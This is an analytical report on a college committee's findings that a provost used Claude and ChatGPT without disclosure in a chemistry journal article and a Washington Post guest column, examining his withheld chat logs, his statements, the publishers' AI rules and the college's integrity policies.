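The committee wrote that it faced "insufficient cooperation from the Provost." It asked for the logs of the personal accounts he had used for his academic and public writing, and he did not provide them. It also asked him to meet at a particular time to discuss his recent work. He was not available then and did not propose another time.

Schnell could have provided his chat logs without technical difficulty, because users can download their own history. This export would have been less reliable than the enterprise logs, because users can delete conversations before exporting. But even a partial export could have shown how he worked on one article.

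#### The case for an adverse inference

When a party holds relevant evidence and fails to produce it without a good reason, courts sometimes allow an adverse inference, meaning that the judge or jury may assume the evidence would have hurt that party. The committee was not a court and did not have to follow this doctrine, but the reasoning behind it is common sense, and several facts here support it.

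The committee had asked Schnell for his personal logs, which he controlled. They were almost certainly relevant, because he had told Semafor that he used ChatGPT on the Post column, and in one prompt in the enterprise logs he told Claude about a draft he had asked ChatGPT to write. The personal logs could also have supported his defense. He said he had written the column from his own thinking and used ChatGPT to refine it. If so, the chat should begin with him pasting in a mostly finished essay, and showing the committee that one conversation would have answered the claim that a machine wrote the piece.

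The obvious explanation for Schnell's refusal to show the logs is that they would have contradicted him. How strongly his refusal supports that explanation depends on how often people with harmless logs would also refuse.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the logs are damaging or harmless, and that 90% of people with damaging logs would withhold them. The observer's estimate after a refusal then depends on the behavior of the people with nothing to hide:

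| Share of people with harmless logs who would refuse | Chance that withheld logs are damaging |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

The figures are illustrative. In the first row, refusing is strong evidence of guilt. In the last row, it is no evidence either way, because innocent and guilty people refuse at the same rate. The argument over the missing logs is therefore mostly about how good the innocent reasons for refusing are.

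#### Privacy

A personal chatbot account may contain much more than drafts. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people often use ChatGPT for health concerns, legal worries and emotional support. A provost might also have asked it about confidential matters involving colleagues. Few people would want to give five work acquaintances a complete history of such conversations.

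The fear of publicity was also realistic. The committee quoted five of Schnell's Claude prompts in its report, one with a typing error corrected in brackets, and the college posted the report online. He couldn't have known in early October that the enterprise logs would be quoted publicly, but he could reasonably have expected something similar to happen to anything else he supplied.

Privacy might help explain why Schnell had used personal accounts for work. In May 2026 The Dartmouth (2026) reported that a chemistry professor had accidentally released student information to the campus through the Claude enterprise portal while testing Claude's ability to grade. Someone who remembered that might have hesitated to put an unpublished manuscript in the portal. This is only a possibility, and the college's guidance told employees to use enterprise accounts for work.

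Privacy is a better reason for refusing to hand over a whole account than for handing over nothing. Schnell could have provided copies of only the conversations about his published writing, or proposed that someone both sides trusted search the account for the titles of his articles. Privacy also doesn't explain why he missed the meeting, where he could have declined to answer personal questions.

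#### Legal advice

A lawyer's advice would explain both refusals more easily. By late September people were publicly demanding that Schnell lose his job, and a dispute over his employment was foreseeable. Lawyers commonly tell clients in that position to say little and not to volunteer documents, even harmless ones. A client who answers questions for two hours can get a date slightly wrong and later look dishonest.

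Chat logs had also become a particular worry for lawyers during 2026. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes a February order from a federal court in New York that required Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defense notes he had drafted with Claude. In August The Washington Post, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), described chatbots as "custodians" of intimate data that opponents in civil lawsuits can seek. Heppner's case was very different from Schnell's, because Heppner was a criminal defendant and Schnell was not accused of any crime. But a lawyer who had read these reports would have had a new reason to be careful about chat logs.

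After his resignation, Schnell referred questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to ABC News. It isn't clear when he hired them or what they told him. Legal advice is a plausible explanation for his silence, but it hasn't been confirmed.

Following such advice also has a drawback. If the logs showed light editing of his own drafts, withholding them meant giving up the best evidence in his favor. This may have mattered less for the Post column, because the paper's rule was so strict that proof of light editing might not have cleared him of breaking it, although it would have helped his reputation.

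#### What the committee made of the gap

The committee said it was answering on the basis of "the limited factfinding completed to date," and that information in Schnell's possession might have further informed its findings. In that passage, it didn't guess at what the logs contained or treat their absence as proof of additional breaches. For the journal article, it cited records it had.

Schnell's refusal to share his personal ChatGPT logs seems to make it somewhat more likely that they would have looked bad for him. He apparently offered no partial alternative, which adds to the suspicion. But the refusal doesn't point to any particular article, rule or act, so nobody can reasonably conclude from it that he must have broken, for example, a third publisher's rules.

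His refusal weakens the claims that only he could verify. He said he developed the substance of his writing himself and AI helped with the language. That may be true, and the detector results don't disprove it. But he had a way to support the claim and chose not to use it, so readers don't have to take his word for it.

Failing to cooperate can also be a fault, whatever the logs contain and whether or not he was hiding anything. A college can expect its chief academic officer to answer questions about his published work, and to suggest another day if he can't make the first appointment. The criticism is weaker if he was following legal advice, because senior employees also have the right to protect themselves. Even then, he could have offered to answer the committee's questions in writing.

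### Why the committee did not use Pangram

The committee states on the first page of its report that its members avoided AI tools both in judging Schnell's AI use and in writing the report. When describing this choice, Palmer mentions that experts think AI detectors may be unreliable.

The choice was reasonable even if Pangram is as accurate as its developers say. Beilock's questions concerned publishers' rules, Schnell's methods and his honesty, and a score for the finished text doesn't settle any of these. The logs gave direct evidence of his methods, and the prompts he typed himself are much harder to dispute than a detector score. Schnell had already raised the issue of bias against non-native speakers, and if the report had relied on Pangram, the argument might have become one about error rates.

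The ban on AI tools in its own work also helped protect the committee from critics who had accused the college's leadership of a double standard. They could easily have faulted the committee for using a chatbot to summarize the evidence or polish its prose while it was examining undisclosed AI use.

Because the committee chose not to use an AI detector, members had to read the logs themselves in less than four weeks. A detector could have screened all 30 published pieces in an afternoon, and the committee could have used the scores to decide where to look hardest for drafts and correspondence. This would have been especially useful for work from 2025, before the enterprise Claude logs began. The committee could have used the scores only to set these priorities and required other evidence for every finding.

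Pangram still had some influence on the review. Semafor and the student newspaper had used the detector to raise the suspicion about Schnell, and without their results there would probably have been no committee. But the committee's findings did not depend on Pangram's accuracy, because the prompts in Schnell's Claude account would still be there even if the detector were badly wrong about his style.

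## The committee's findings on a journal article and a newspaper column

All five prompts the committee quoted concern one research article, *Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics*, written by Schnell alone. The Wiley journal ChemSystemsChem published it on 16 September 2026, three weeks after Semafor published his explanation of the AI use in his Washington Post column. The committee found that he had used Claude extensively on the article without telling the journal. The committee's second finding concerned the column.

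### What the article is about

Chemical kinetics is the study of how fast reactions go. Chemists measure the concentration of a substance over time and work out how quickly it changes. This rate is the first derivative of the concentration, and the second derivative is how quickly the rate itself changes. The equivalents for a moving car are position, speed and acceleration. Schnell's title refers to the acceleration of a chemical reaction, and "reviving" implies that chemists have neglected it.

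Suppose a chemist measures the product of a reaction once a minute and gets 0, 1, 4, 9, 14, 17 and 18 units. The gain in each minute is 1, 3, 5, 5, 3 and 1. That gain changes by +2, +2, 0, −2 and −2, so the reaction speeds up, holds steady and then slows down. A reaction whose product helps make more of itself behaves this way, speeding up as the product accumulates and slowing as the starting material runs out. If every molecule instead has the same constant chance of converting, the reaction only slows down, because fewer molecules remain each minute. Acceleration can therefore help a chemist tell one mechanism from another.

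It is also easy to get wrong. If the third reading came out as 5 instead of 4, the first three changes would be +3, 0 and +1 instead of +2, +2 and 0, which would hide the steady speeding up. Estimating acceleration from real measurements requires code that handles such errors well, so AI help with the code could matter as much as AI help with the prose.

### The five prompts

A journal's editor sends a submitted paper to reviewers, or referees, who know the field. If they find serious problems that the author might be able to fix, the editor asks for major revisions. The author returns a new version with a letter answering the criticisms. In the report Dartmouth College published, the committee wrote that Schnell turned to Claude after being asked for major revisions. It found that he used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript, troubleshoot errors in computer code and generate figures,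 and it quoted five prompts as examples.

In the first prompt, Schnell asked Claude for a mock referee report. He gave Claude the paper, its supplementary materials and its code repository, and told it to imagine being a reviewer with expertise in "nonlinear chemical dynamics and mathematical chemical kinetics." Researchers often ask colleagues for this kind of criticism, and Schnell was uploading his own work rather than someone else's confidential manuscript. A mock report can change a paper a lot if the author acts on it, even though the report itself adds no text to the paper.

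In this prompt, Schnell wrote that he was getting ready to submit the paper to ChemSystemsChem, which is odd if the journal's reviewers had already commented on it. He may have meant the revised version, or a different journal may have reviewed the paper earlier. He also told Claude that the paper was "not biological, but rather chemical", which would fit a move from a biology journal. If he first used AI during the revision, he had nothing to declare when he originally submitted the paper, but should have disclosed it when he sent back the new version. The committee found no disclosure at submission or at publication.

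In the second prompt, Schnell asked Claude to edit the paper, not just give advice. He supplied its TeX files, the source text that typesetting software turns into pages with equations, and asked Claude to make "the corrections" to the files and the repository. He also asked for any new figures Claude had to generate and a list of its changes "so that I can take a look into it", which suggests that he meant to check the work. Claude's list could leave something out, so a careful author would also compare the old and new files with software that highlights every altered line. The prompt doesn't show whether Schnell did.

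It also doesn't show where the corrections came from. If human reviewers asked for them and Schnell decided how to respond, Claude was carrying out people's decisions. If they came from Claude's mock referee report, Claude both proposed and made the changes, and Schnell approved them. An author might have to disclose the editing in either case, but Claude's role would be much larger in the second.

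The third prompt was about the layout of figure 5. Schnell wanted to remove the legend at the top because the caption already described it. He also pointed out that the label "nominal 95%" overlapped a blue line, which shows he had looked at the figure closely. In statistics, a nominal 95% interval is a range designed to contain the true value 95% of the time, so the figure probably dealt with the uncertainty of some estimate. Neither change affects the science. However, researchers usually draw such figures with code, and a model that rewrites the code to move a label can accidentally change the data shown, so someone has to check the new version.

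In the fourth prompt, which was about substance, Schnell asked whether Claude could find "any scientific issue with the paper, problem or contradiction" that would prevent him from submitting it. If Claude found nothing, its answer did not change the article. But if it found a mistake in a derivation and Schnell fixed it, Claude had contributed to the argument, and many authors would thank a colleague by name for catching such a mistake.

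In the fifth prompt, Schnell told Claude that he had made the corrections to the introduction and had "asked ChatGPT to write a version of the response." He included ChatGPT's version and asked whether Claude would change anything in its own after seeing it. The response was presumably his letter to the reviewers. If so, two AI models had each drafted a version, and Schnell might have sent one of them, combined them or written his own. Readers don't normally see this letter, but the editor relies on it when deciding whether to accept the paper and expects the reasons in it to be the author's.

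### What the prompts leave open

The prompts are good evidence of what Schnell asked for. He gave Claude the whole manuscript and had it work on the text, the code and the figures. But the prompts can't show how much of Claude's work was published. The committee reviewed the logs and concluded that Claude had substantially edited the manuscript. Its account of the article quotes none of Claude's replies and doesn't count the sentences or lines of code that changed, so readers have to trust the five people who saw the logs about the amount of editing.

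If the logs had included the files, the committee could have counted the sentences Claude changed. It would have needed the version of the article Schnell uploaded, the version Claude returned and the version the journal published. A sentence that appears in the second and third versions but not the first probably came from Claude. The committee could then have reported, for example, that 40 of the article's 200 sentences were of this kind. Without such a figure, "substantially edit" could mean a rewritten introduction or a few small corrections on every page.

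The prompts are weaker evidence about who had the ideas. Schnell already had a paper, supplementary materials and code when he asked for the mock report. He had also worked on reaction rates for decades, so the central idea was probably his. He didn't ask Claude to choose a topic or derive a result in any of the five prompts. But he was also using ChatGPT, and the committee never saw the logs of his personal accounts, so he could have used AI on an earlier draft without it appearing in the Claude logs.

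None of the five prompts is a simple request to improve his English either. Schnell said in a statement to the student newspaper, quoted by ABC News, that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization" and efficiency. The committee chose its examples and may have left out many routine language requests because they would have been weaker evidence. Still, looking for contradictions in a paper and drafting a reply to its reviewers go beyond copyediting.

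Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, argues that Schnell used AI as an editor, and that refining expression is very different from outsourcing thought. The prompt about figure 5 fits her description, as does the request for corrections if Schnell or the reviewers had decided what to correct. The search for scientific problems is harder to classify, because human colleagues also look for contradictions and nobody calls that outsourcing. The letter to the reviewers fits her description least, because an author who defends a paper against criticism has to think about the science.

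Her distinction is more relevant to whether Schnell deserves credit for the article than to whether he broke the journal's rule, because the committee understood the rule to cover editing too.

### The journal's rule on AI

According to the committee, the policies in effect when Schnell submitted the article and when the journal accepted and published it all required authors to disclose "AI use of this kind." Schnell acknowledged that the article had no disclosure and told Beilock in an email that including one "would have been the best approach."

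Schnell disagreed about what the rule covered. He thought it applied only to developing a paper with AI, substantive edits and translation, and said he had done none of these. The second prompt makes this hard to accept, because when reviewers ask for major revisions, an author who has a model correct the manuscript and code is normally making substantive edits. He could still be right if "the corrections" were all trivial, such as misspelled names and broken references. But the committee, which had seen more of the logs than five prompts, thought the editing was substantial.

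Schnell and the committee also disagreed about when the publisher began requiring AI disclosure. Schnell said he had relied on the author instructions from before 2025, which the publisher had since updated to request AI disclosures. The committee found no support for this and concluded from its own review of the publisher's policies that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023.

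The earlier date is plausible. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, advised authors to disclose AI tools used to write a manuscript, produce its images or analyze its data. A large publisher that waited until 2025 to adopt a similar rule would have been slow. But this is only circumstantial evidence. A dated copy of the publisher's 2023 policy would be stronger, and would also show whether it exempted light editing.

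Schnell and the committee may have been describing different documents. He referred to "author instructions", which a journal usually keeps on its own website, while the committee referred to the publisher's policies. Authors generally have to follow both. If the publisher adopted the requirement for all its journals in 2023 and this journal didn't add it to its instructions until 2025, Schnell could have remembered the old instructions correctly and still have been wrong about when the requirement began.

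The disagreement about dates hardly affects whether he broke the rule. Even by his account, the instructions had changed by the time the article appeared in September 2026, and they had probably changed before he asked Claude for help, because Dartmouth only announced campus-wide access to Claude in December 2025. The date matters more to his excuse. A busy author can easily miss a recent change in a journal's instructions, but missing a three-year-old rule is harder to explain, especially for someone who published as often as he did.

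### The Washington Post column

Schnell's column, "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem", appeared on 9 August 2026. According to The Dartmouth, he wanted a degree to distinguish what students can do unaided from "what they can accomplish with AI."

This distinction matters even when nobody cheats. Two economics graduates might have identical grades even though one can build a forecast from raw data without help and the other can do it only with an AI model. An employer might be happy to hire either of them but would want to know which was which, and couldn't tell from an ordinary transcript. Catching more cheats wouldn't solve the problem, because students in a course that allows AI can get the same grades with different abilities without breaking any rule.

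Schnell's argument implies that people should be able to tell when someone has used AI, not that using it is wrong. This makes his own case awkward, because the Post had a rule separating unaided writing from AI-assisted writing, much as he wanted degrees to do for students' work. A reader who knew the rule would have assumed that he wrote the column without AI.

#### The Post's rule

A Post spokesperson told Semafor that guest writers must confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software." Albergotti reports no exception for grammar or small changes. Read literally, the rule seems to forbid even a spell checker. The wording would make more sense for photographs, where "manipulated" and "editing software" have familiar meanings, but the spokesperson applied it to guest columns.

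If the Post enforced the rule literally, it would have to reject columns from nearly everyone who uses a modern word processor, so a trivial breach would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Schnell's use of ChatGPT wasn't trivial, because he said he used it to refine some of his arguments as well as to check grammar. An editor who wanted to keep AI out of the opinion pages would certainly care about the arguments.

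Other newspapers might have treated the same column differently. The Financial Times prohibits AI in the writing process, while the Wall Street Journal is much more permissive. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal found no violation of its policies in the column that Stanley Druckenmiller wrote with AI. Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's editorial page, said the paper had known Druckenmiller for years and that nobody could doubt the column was "his genuine opinion." The Journal's news reporters work under separate standards.

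| Newspaper | Position on AI in guest columns | Would the help that Schnell described break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Writers must confirm that they did not use AI or editing software to create or manipulate the submission | Yes |
| Financial Times | Prohibits AI in the writing process | Almost certainly |
| The New York Times | Prohibits AI in developing and drafting guest essays | Probably, because refining an argument is part of developing it |
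| The Wall Street Journal | Asks whether the argument is the author's own and whether the author has the standing to make it | Probably not, if the ideas were his |

A provost has the standing to write about what a degree should certify, so Schnell might have published the same column in the Journal without breaking a rule, as long as its editors believed the argument was his. His breach was sending it to a newspaper that had asked for writing without AI.

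The Post's strict rule doesn't seem to have kept AI out of its guest columns. Of the 50 guest articles that Pangram labeled wholly or partly AI-generated in Semafor's test, 17 were in the Post and 12 in the Times, which leaves 21 for the Journal. Ranking the papers would require knowing how many guest columns each one published, and some of the labels may be wrong. But if Pangram is even roughly right, Schnell was not the only guest writer at the Post who used AI.

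#### The evidence on the column

The committee called the column a "clear violation" of the newspaper's stated policy. Without the ChatGPT logs, it couldn't trace how the column developed the way it could with the article. It could draw on what Schnell had told other people, his laptop, and whatever the Claude logs contained about the column.

Schnell's statement to Semafor about refining his arguments with ChatGPT is strong evidence by itself. The Post's rule requires writers to disclose AI help even when it isn't major, so the fairly modest help he described is enough to show a breach.

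His defenses at the time don't change this. The rule applies to the text a writer submits, so the Post's edits are irrelevant. Bias against non-native speakers would be a reason to doubt the column's Pangram score, but the finding of a breach doesn't depend on that score.

Neither Albergotti nor ABC News reports whether Schnell gave the Post its required confirmation that the submission was free of AI, or how the paper asks for it. The breach would be more serious if he gave that confirmation, which would have been untrue, than if he carelessly missed the rule. He might have mentioned ChatGPT to an editor while working on the column, but he didn't claim this in his statement to Semafor, and the committee found that he had failed to disclose his use of AI.

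### The strength of the two cases

The evidence that Schnell broke a rule is stronger for the column than for the article. The Post said its rule barred AI, and Schnell said he had used it. For the article, the finding also depends on whether Claude's help was substantial enough to require disclosure, which is a matter of judgment. The logs are fairly good evidence that it was, but Schnell disagreed.

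The journal article provides much better evidence of how Schnell worked than the column does, because the logs contain his requests as he typed them, when he had no reason to think that a committee would read them. The most detailed account of his work on the column is the one he gave after a reporter had asked about it. He would have broken the Post's rule whether ChatGPT changed six sentences or rewrote the whole essay.

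Complying would also have required different steps for each piece. For the journal article, a short statement naming the AI tools and what he used them for would probably have been enough, and he could have kept every change Claude made. The summary above Palmer's article is misleading about this case. It describes the committee as finding that he "overused" AI, but the committee objected to the missing disclosure rather than the amount of AI. For the column, a disclosure wouldn't have satisfied the Post's rule, so he would have had to write it without ChatGPT or send it to another newspaper.

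In both cases, the committee was interpreting another organization's rule, and the publisher is usually the better authority on what its rule means. If the editors of ChemSystemsChem said that authors didn't have to declare the kind of help Schnell received, the finding on the article would be hard to defend. It is harder to see how the Post could clear Schnell, because its rule is so broad. When Semafor asked about the flagged columns, the Post's spokesperson cited the newspaper's policy but did not comment on them individually.

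### "At least one" and "at least two"

In the summary of its report, the committee found that Schnell had violated "at least one publication's AI use and/or disclosure requirement," while in the body it counted violations "in at least two instances."

In one sentence, the committee's summary refers to "at least one" publication and then adds separately that Schnell failed to disclose his use of AI in violation of a national newspaper's policy. The journal article and the Post column make two breaches, which matches the body. Someone who read only the first half of the sentence would conclude that the committee had confirmed just one.

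The phrase "and/or" is there because publishers' rules differ. The journal allowed AI but required authors to disclose it, while the Post required writers to confirm that they hadn't used it. "At least" is there because the committee examined only some of his writings, not because it had found a third breach and left it out.

The two passages also differ in what they imply about the column. In the summary, the committee wrote that Schnell used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing" in violation of at least one publication's requirement. For the newspaper, it mentioned only his failure to disclose. In the body, it wrote that he had used AI to "materially alter his published work" and then counted both cases together, which could suggest that AI had materially altered the column too. The summary is safer to rely on, because the committee could judge from the logs how much Claude had changed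 the article but had no such record of what ChatGPT did to the column.

### Corrections

It isn't clear whether either publisher has corrected or annotated its piece. Palmer's article of 28 October and the Associated Press story that ABC News carried the next day don't mention a correction. This isn't strong evidence against one, because journals can take months to issue corrections and news outlets rarely cover them.

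A journal can correct a missing disclosure without retracting the article, usually by publishing a short notice, linked to the original, that adds the statement. This would suit Schnell's article, since the committee's finding was about disclosure and did not allege any error in the results. A retraction would make sense only if someone found that the science was unreliable. Schnell emailed the journal on 6 October to describe his use of ChatGPT, which gave its editors a basis for a notice. However, he didn't mention Claude, so a notice based only on his email would omit the tool that the committee had the most evidence about.

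Newspapers usually add an editor's note. In August 2026 the Financial Times added one to a guest column after readers questioned whether AI had written it, and acknowledged that AI had been used to shorten it. The Wall Street Journal added no note to Druckenmiller's column, even after he confirmed using AI, which was consistent with its position that he had not broken its rules. The Post would find it harder to justify leaving out a note because its rule is much stricter. But if it added one to Schnell's column, readers could reasonably ask about the other 16 guest articles that Pangram had flagged.

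## The committee's findings on honesty and Dartmouth's own rules

Beilock had asked the committee whether Schnell was honest about his AI use and whether that use would violate Dartmouth policy. The committee answered that he "was not forthcoming" and that he "fell short of the standards" in three college policies. It avoided the word "violation" in both answers, although it used the word when discussing the publishers' rules.

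### Schnell's five statements

Schnell described his AI use at least five times between August and October 2026: once to Semafor, twice to The Dartmouth, once to Beilock and once to the journal that published his article. He made each statement after reporters or the college had begun asking about his writing.

#### The reply to Semafor

According to ABC News, Schnell said in August that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" in the Washington Post column and that the column came from his "own thinking." The committee did not have his ChatGPT logs, so it could not test either claim directly. Pangram's score of 100% suggests that AI had reworded most of the column, which seems like more than refining a few arguments. But an author who pastes in a whole essay and asks for help with two paragraphs may get the whole essay back reworded, so Schnell could have described his request accurately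 while understating the result.

The reply also hurt him, because he admitted using AI on the arguments of a column for a newspaper that barred it. Someone determined to hide his AI use would more likely have denied it or admitted only to a grammar check. The admission is therefore evidence that he was honest with the reporter, though not that he was honest with the Post.

#### The two statements to The Dartmouth

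On 18 September Schnell emailed The Dartmouth a general account of how he worked, which The Floating Continent quotes from the newspaper's report. He said he used AI to copyedit, to make his language and organization clearer, and to write more efficiently. He said he developed the ideas and arguments, did the research and evaluated the sources himself, and he claimed to "determine the structure, prepare drafts and decide what appears in the final text."

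This account gives AI a smaller role in the substance of his writing than his reply to Semafor did. In August he said that AI had refined some of his arguments, but in September he said the arguments were his own work. It also isn't obvious how AI could improve the organization of a piece if he determined its structure. Both could be true if he chose among the model's suggestions, and an email to a newspaper doesn't have to cover everything.

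The Claude logs are better evidence of whether the email was accurate. ChemSystemsChem had published Schnell's article two days before the email, and his prompts for that article went well beyond copyediting, clarity and organization. The email therefore gave an incomplete account of how he used AI in research, even if it was accurate about his newspaper columns.

The Dartmouth then ran the email through Pangram, which scored it 100%. Schnell explained that he had written a draft, accepted "several suggestions (including reworded sentences)" from an AI tool, made minor changes and sent it. He added, "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature."

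Many senior officials would agree with that last sentence, because they sign letters and give speeches that their staff drafted. On this view, the person who signs a text is responsible for it, and it matters little who chose the words. But taking responsibility isn't enough for a publisher that also wants to know how the author produced the text.

The email doesn't seem to have broken any rule, since newspapers don't usually ask the people they quote to disclose AI use, but it was still unwise. The Floating Continent calls it "astonishing" to have an LLM write an email denying that one relies on LLMs too much. Schnell also didn't explain how he had written the email until after the newspaper tested it.

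#### The email to Beilock

The Dartmouth published its investigation on 21 September, and the next day Schnell wrote to the president about the journal article. According to Dartmouth College's report, he said he had relied on old author instructions and revised the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors." He was admitting carelessness, which is plausible because researchers who have published for decades often assume they know what a journal requires.

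He then described the new instructions, so he had apparently looked them up by that point. He wrote that he had not used AI for anything the instructions required authors to disclose, such as developing the paper or editing it substantively.

The committee rejected Schnell's account of when the publisher's rule began, but an author can get such a date wrong without lying. His denial of substantive edits is more serious because it concerned his own work, and he knew what he had asked Claude to do. "Substantive" is not a precise term, and Schnell may have meant that Claude hadn't changed the science. But Beilock had probably not read the logs at that point, and his email would not have led her to expect the substantial editing the committee found in them.

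#### The email to the journal

On 6 October, eleven days into the review, Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT to refine the language and exposition, to review Python code and documentation, and for "consistency checks across the manuscript, Supporting Information, and figures," but he didn't mention Claude.

In his email to Beilock two weeks earlier, he had denied that AI helped develop the paper or edited it substantively. In this one, he listed help with code and a check on whether the parts of the paper agreed with each other, which concerns its content as well as its language. He could argue that checking isn't editing, but the second email describes a noticeably larger role for AI.

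The email left out Claude and some of the work that AI had done. It mentioned figures only in connection with consistency checks. An editor who read it would have concluded that one AI model had polished and checked the paper. According to the committee, Schnell had also used a second model, Claude, to edit the manuscript, fix code and generate figures.

Forgetting about Claude is a possible but weak explanation, even though people who use several AI models don't always keep track of which one did what. He discussed ChatGPT's draft in one of his Claude prompts, so he had used both models on the same task, and by October he had good reason to check his records. Deliberate concealment is also a doubtful explanation because the college controlled the Claude account and could read its logs, although the journal's editors, to whom he was writing, could not.

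### What "not forthcoming" means

Being forthcoming means offering relevant information without having to be pressed for it. A person can answer every question truthfully and still fail to do this. Suppose a tenant asks whether the roof has leaked this year. A landlord who truthfully says no, but knowingly leaves out that it leaked in each of the previous five winters, hasn't been forthcoming.

The committee answered Beilock's question about honesty with a phrase that doesn't accuse Schnell of lying, rather than a plain "no." The phrase could refer to several different faults, and each needs different evidence.

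| Possible fault | What someone would have to show | Closest example in this case |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The statement was untrue and, for a lie, he knew it | Telling Beilock that AI had made no substantive edits |
| Omission | He left out something the recipient needed to know | Naming ChatGPT but not Claude to the journal |
| Mistaken belief about a rule | He sincerely misremembered or misread the rule | Saying that the publisher began requiring disclosure in 2025 |
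| Refusal to supply records | He had the records and did not provide them when asked | Withholding the logs of his personal AI accounts |

"Not forthcoming" fits the omissions and the refusal best. In its summary, the committee gave no reasons for the phrase, but it described several facts that support it regardless of what Schnell was thinking: the missing disclosures to the publishers, the email that left out Claude, the personal logs he withheld and the meeting he didn't reschedule.

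Schnell's omission of Claude is probably the best evidence. He was writing specifically to disclose his AI use, to editors who were entitled to know about it, while a committee was examining the same subject. The withheld logs are weaker evidence because he may have withheld them on legal advice or for private reasons.

His mistake about the date adds little evidence that he was dishonest. If he sincerely thought the disclosure rule was new, he was careless about the rule rather than secretive about AI. The committee wrote only that it "did not find support" for his claim and did not say that he made it up.

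The most damaging finding would have been proof that Schnell deliberately made a false statement. His statement "This wasn't the case" comes closest, but to call it a lie, the committee would have had to show that Schnell himself considered Claude's work substantive editing. The committee never got an interview with him, in which it could have asked what he meant.

Schnell told a reporter about ChatGPT, acknowledged to the president that his article lacked a disclosure, and contacted the journal, so he was not completely secretive. But his description of the article to the journal left out much of what the committee had found, and he tended to give details only after someone else had discovered a problem. "Not forthcoming" seems a fair description of that pattern, but calling it "dishonest" would require better evidence about what he knew and intended.

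### The three Dartmouth standards

In its summary, the committee named the three policies together, without saying which acts violated which passages. One act can break several rules, so the committee's sentence covers far fewer acts than the six faults a reader could count in it: a breach of a publication's rule, a failure to disclose AI use to a newspaper, a lack of openness, and a failure to meet each of the three policies.

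None of the three policies mentions AI. The college's most direct advice to faculty on the subject is its May 2026 guidance on noting AI's role in written work. That guidance isn't one of the three, probably because it was advisory.

#### The Code of Ethical Conduct

Dartmouth's *Code of Ethical Conduct* covers trustees, faculty, staff and student employees, so it covered the provost. Much of it concerns running an institution, including contracts, gifts, financial records and antitrust law. The passage most relevant to Schnell's writing requires everyone covered to "strive at all times to maintain the highest standards of quality and integrity." The code also warns that even the appearance of misconduct can severely damage the college's reputation.

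This wording is so broad that almost any embarrassing lapse could fall short of it. It would be a poor basis for punishing a junior employee, because hardly anyone always maintains the highest standards. It suits a provost somewhat better, because a provost's published work reflects on the college more than most people's does. Beilock also wrote, in the message Dartmouth published on 28 October, that she expects "senior leaders to hold themselves to the highest standards."

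The code's clause on investigations is much more specific: "All employees should cooperate fully in the investigation of any misconduct." It applies fairly directly to the withheld logs and the missed meeting, although Schnell could object that the committee wasn't conducting a formal misconduct investigation.

#### The Academic Honor Principle

According to Palmer, critics accused Schnell of violating the honor code. They were partly right, because Dartmouth's general honor principle covers everyone, but its detailed rules cover only students.

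The general principle in Dartmouth's *Principles of Community* makes faculty, staff and students responsible for maintaining "a culture of integrity, honesty, and respect" in scholarship, creative work, teaching and learning. Schnell was a senior administrator with faculty appointments, and a journal article is scholarship, so the principle covered him.

The same document contains a "Principle of Community," adopted in 1980, that concerns the life and work of students. The college treats it as a statement of aspirations that can't be the basis for a disciplinary hearing. The names are similar, but the document doesn't place this restriction on the honor principle.

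The detailed rules are in Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Policy for Undergraduate Students in the Arts and Sciences*, which applies to undergraduates and to special students who aren't seeking a degree. Its examples of misconduct include plagiarism and using generative AI in ways the instructor hasn't permitted. Suspected cases go to a student conduct office. Faculty members' role under the policy is to decide which tools students may use in their courses and to model integrity in their own work.

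The requirement to acknowledge AI is in Dartmouth's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* (2024). These apply to students, so Schnell didn't break them. His critics had a stronger argument about fairness, because a first-year student who used ChatGPT on an essay the way Schnell described using it for his column would have had to acknowledge it. One of Dartmouth's sample acknowledgments for students is for an essay that Claude had only proofread, and it includes the prompt, the model's version and the date.

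The provost's office was responsible for these guidelines. The college last revised them on 2 September 2025, two months after Schnell became provost. He may not have read the revised version closely, but it would be surprising if he had no idea that the college expected students to acknowledge even light AI help.

Under the student policy, a violation can also result from carelessness, ignorance or negligence. Intent is one factor in how the college responds. An undergraduate who said he hadn't checked the latest instructions might get a lighter penalty, but he would still have committed a violation. Schnell gave Beilock much the same explanation for his article.

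The honor principle binds a provost, but it's hard to say exactly what would breach it. It doesn't require disclosure, and one missing statement in one journal doesn't destroy a culture of honesty. Still, a provost has unusual influence over that culture, and students had noticed the difference between what the college asked of them and what Schnell did. "Fell short" is about as strong a conclusion as the principle's wording supports.

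#### Geisel's professionalism policy

The Geisel School of Medicine's *Policy on Expectations for Professionalism for Faculty, Non-Faculty Academics, and Staff* (2021) has the most specific wording. It requires people to be honest and to provide "full, truthful and accurate information" in their scholarship and elsewhere. What Schnell's email said about ChatGPT may have been truthful, but it wasn't a full account because it left out Claude.

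The policy also extends the principles of attribution in published research to op-eds like the Post column. But the passage concerns credit for the ideas and work of "others," and the school approved it in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. The school presumably meant people, and nobody owes a language model credit the way they owe it to a colleague.

The attribution rule could cover AI indirectly, because Geisel's policy refers to guidelines from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has told authors since 2023 to disclose help from AI. The policy now includes AI disclosure if it follows those guidelines as they change, but not if it adopted only the version that existed in 2021. The committee didn't need this argument for the journal article, because the requirement to give full and accurate information applies to scholarship anyway.

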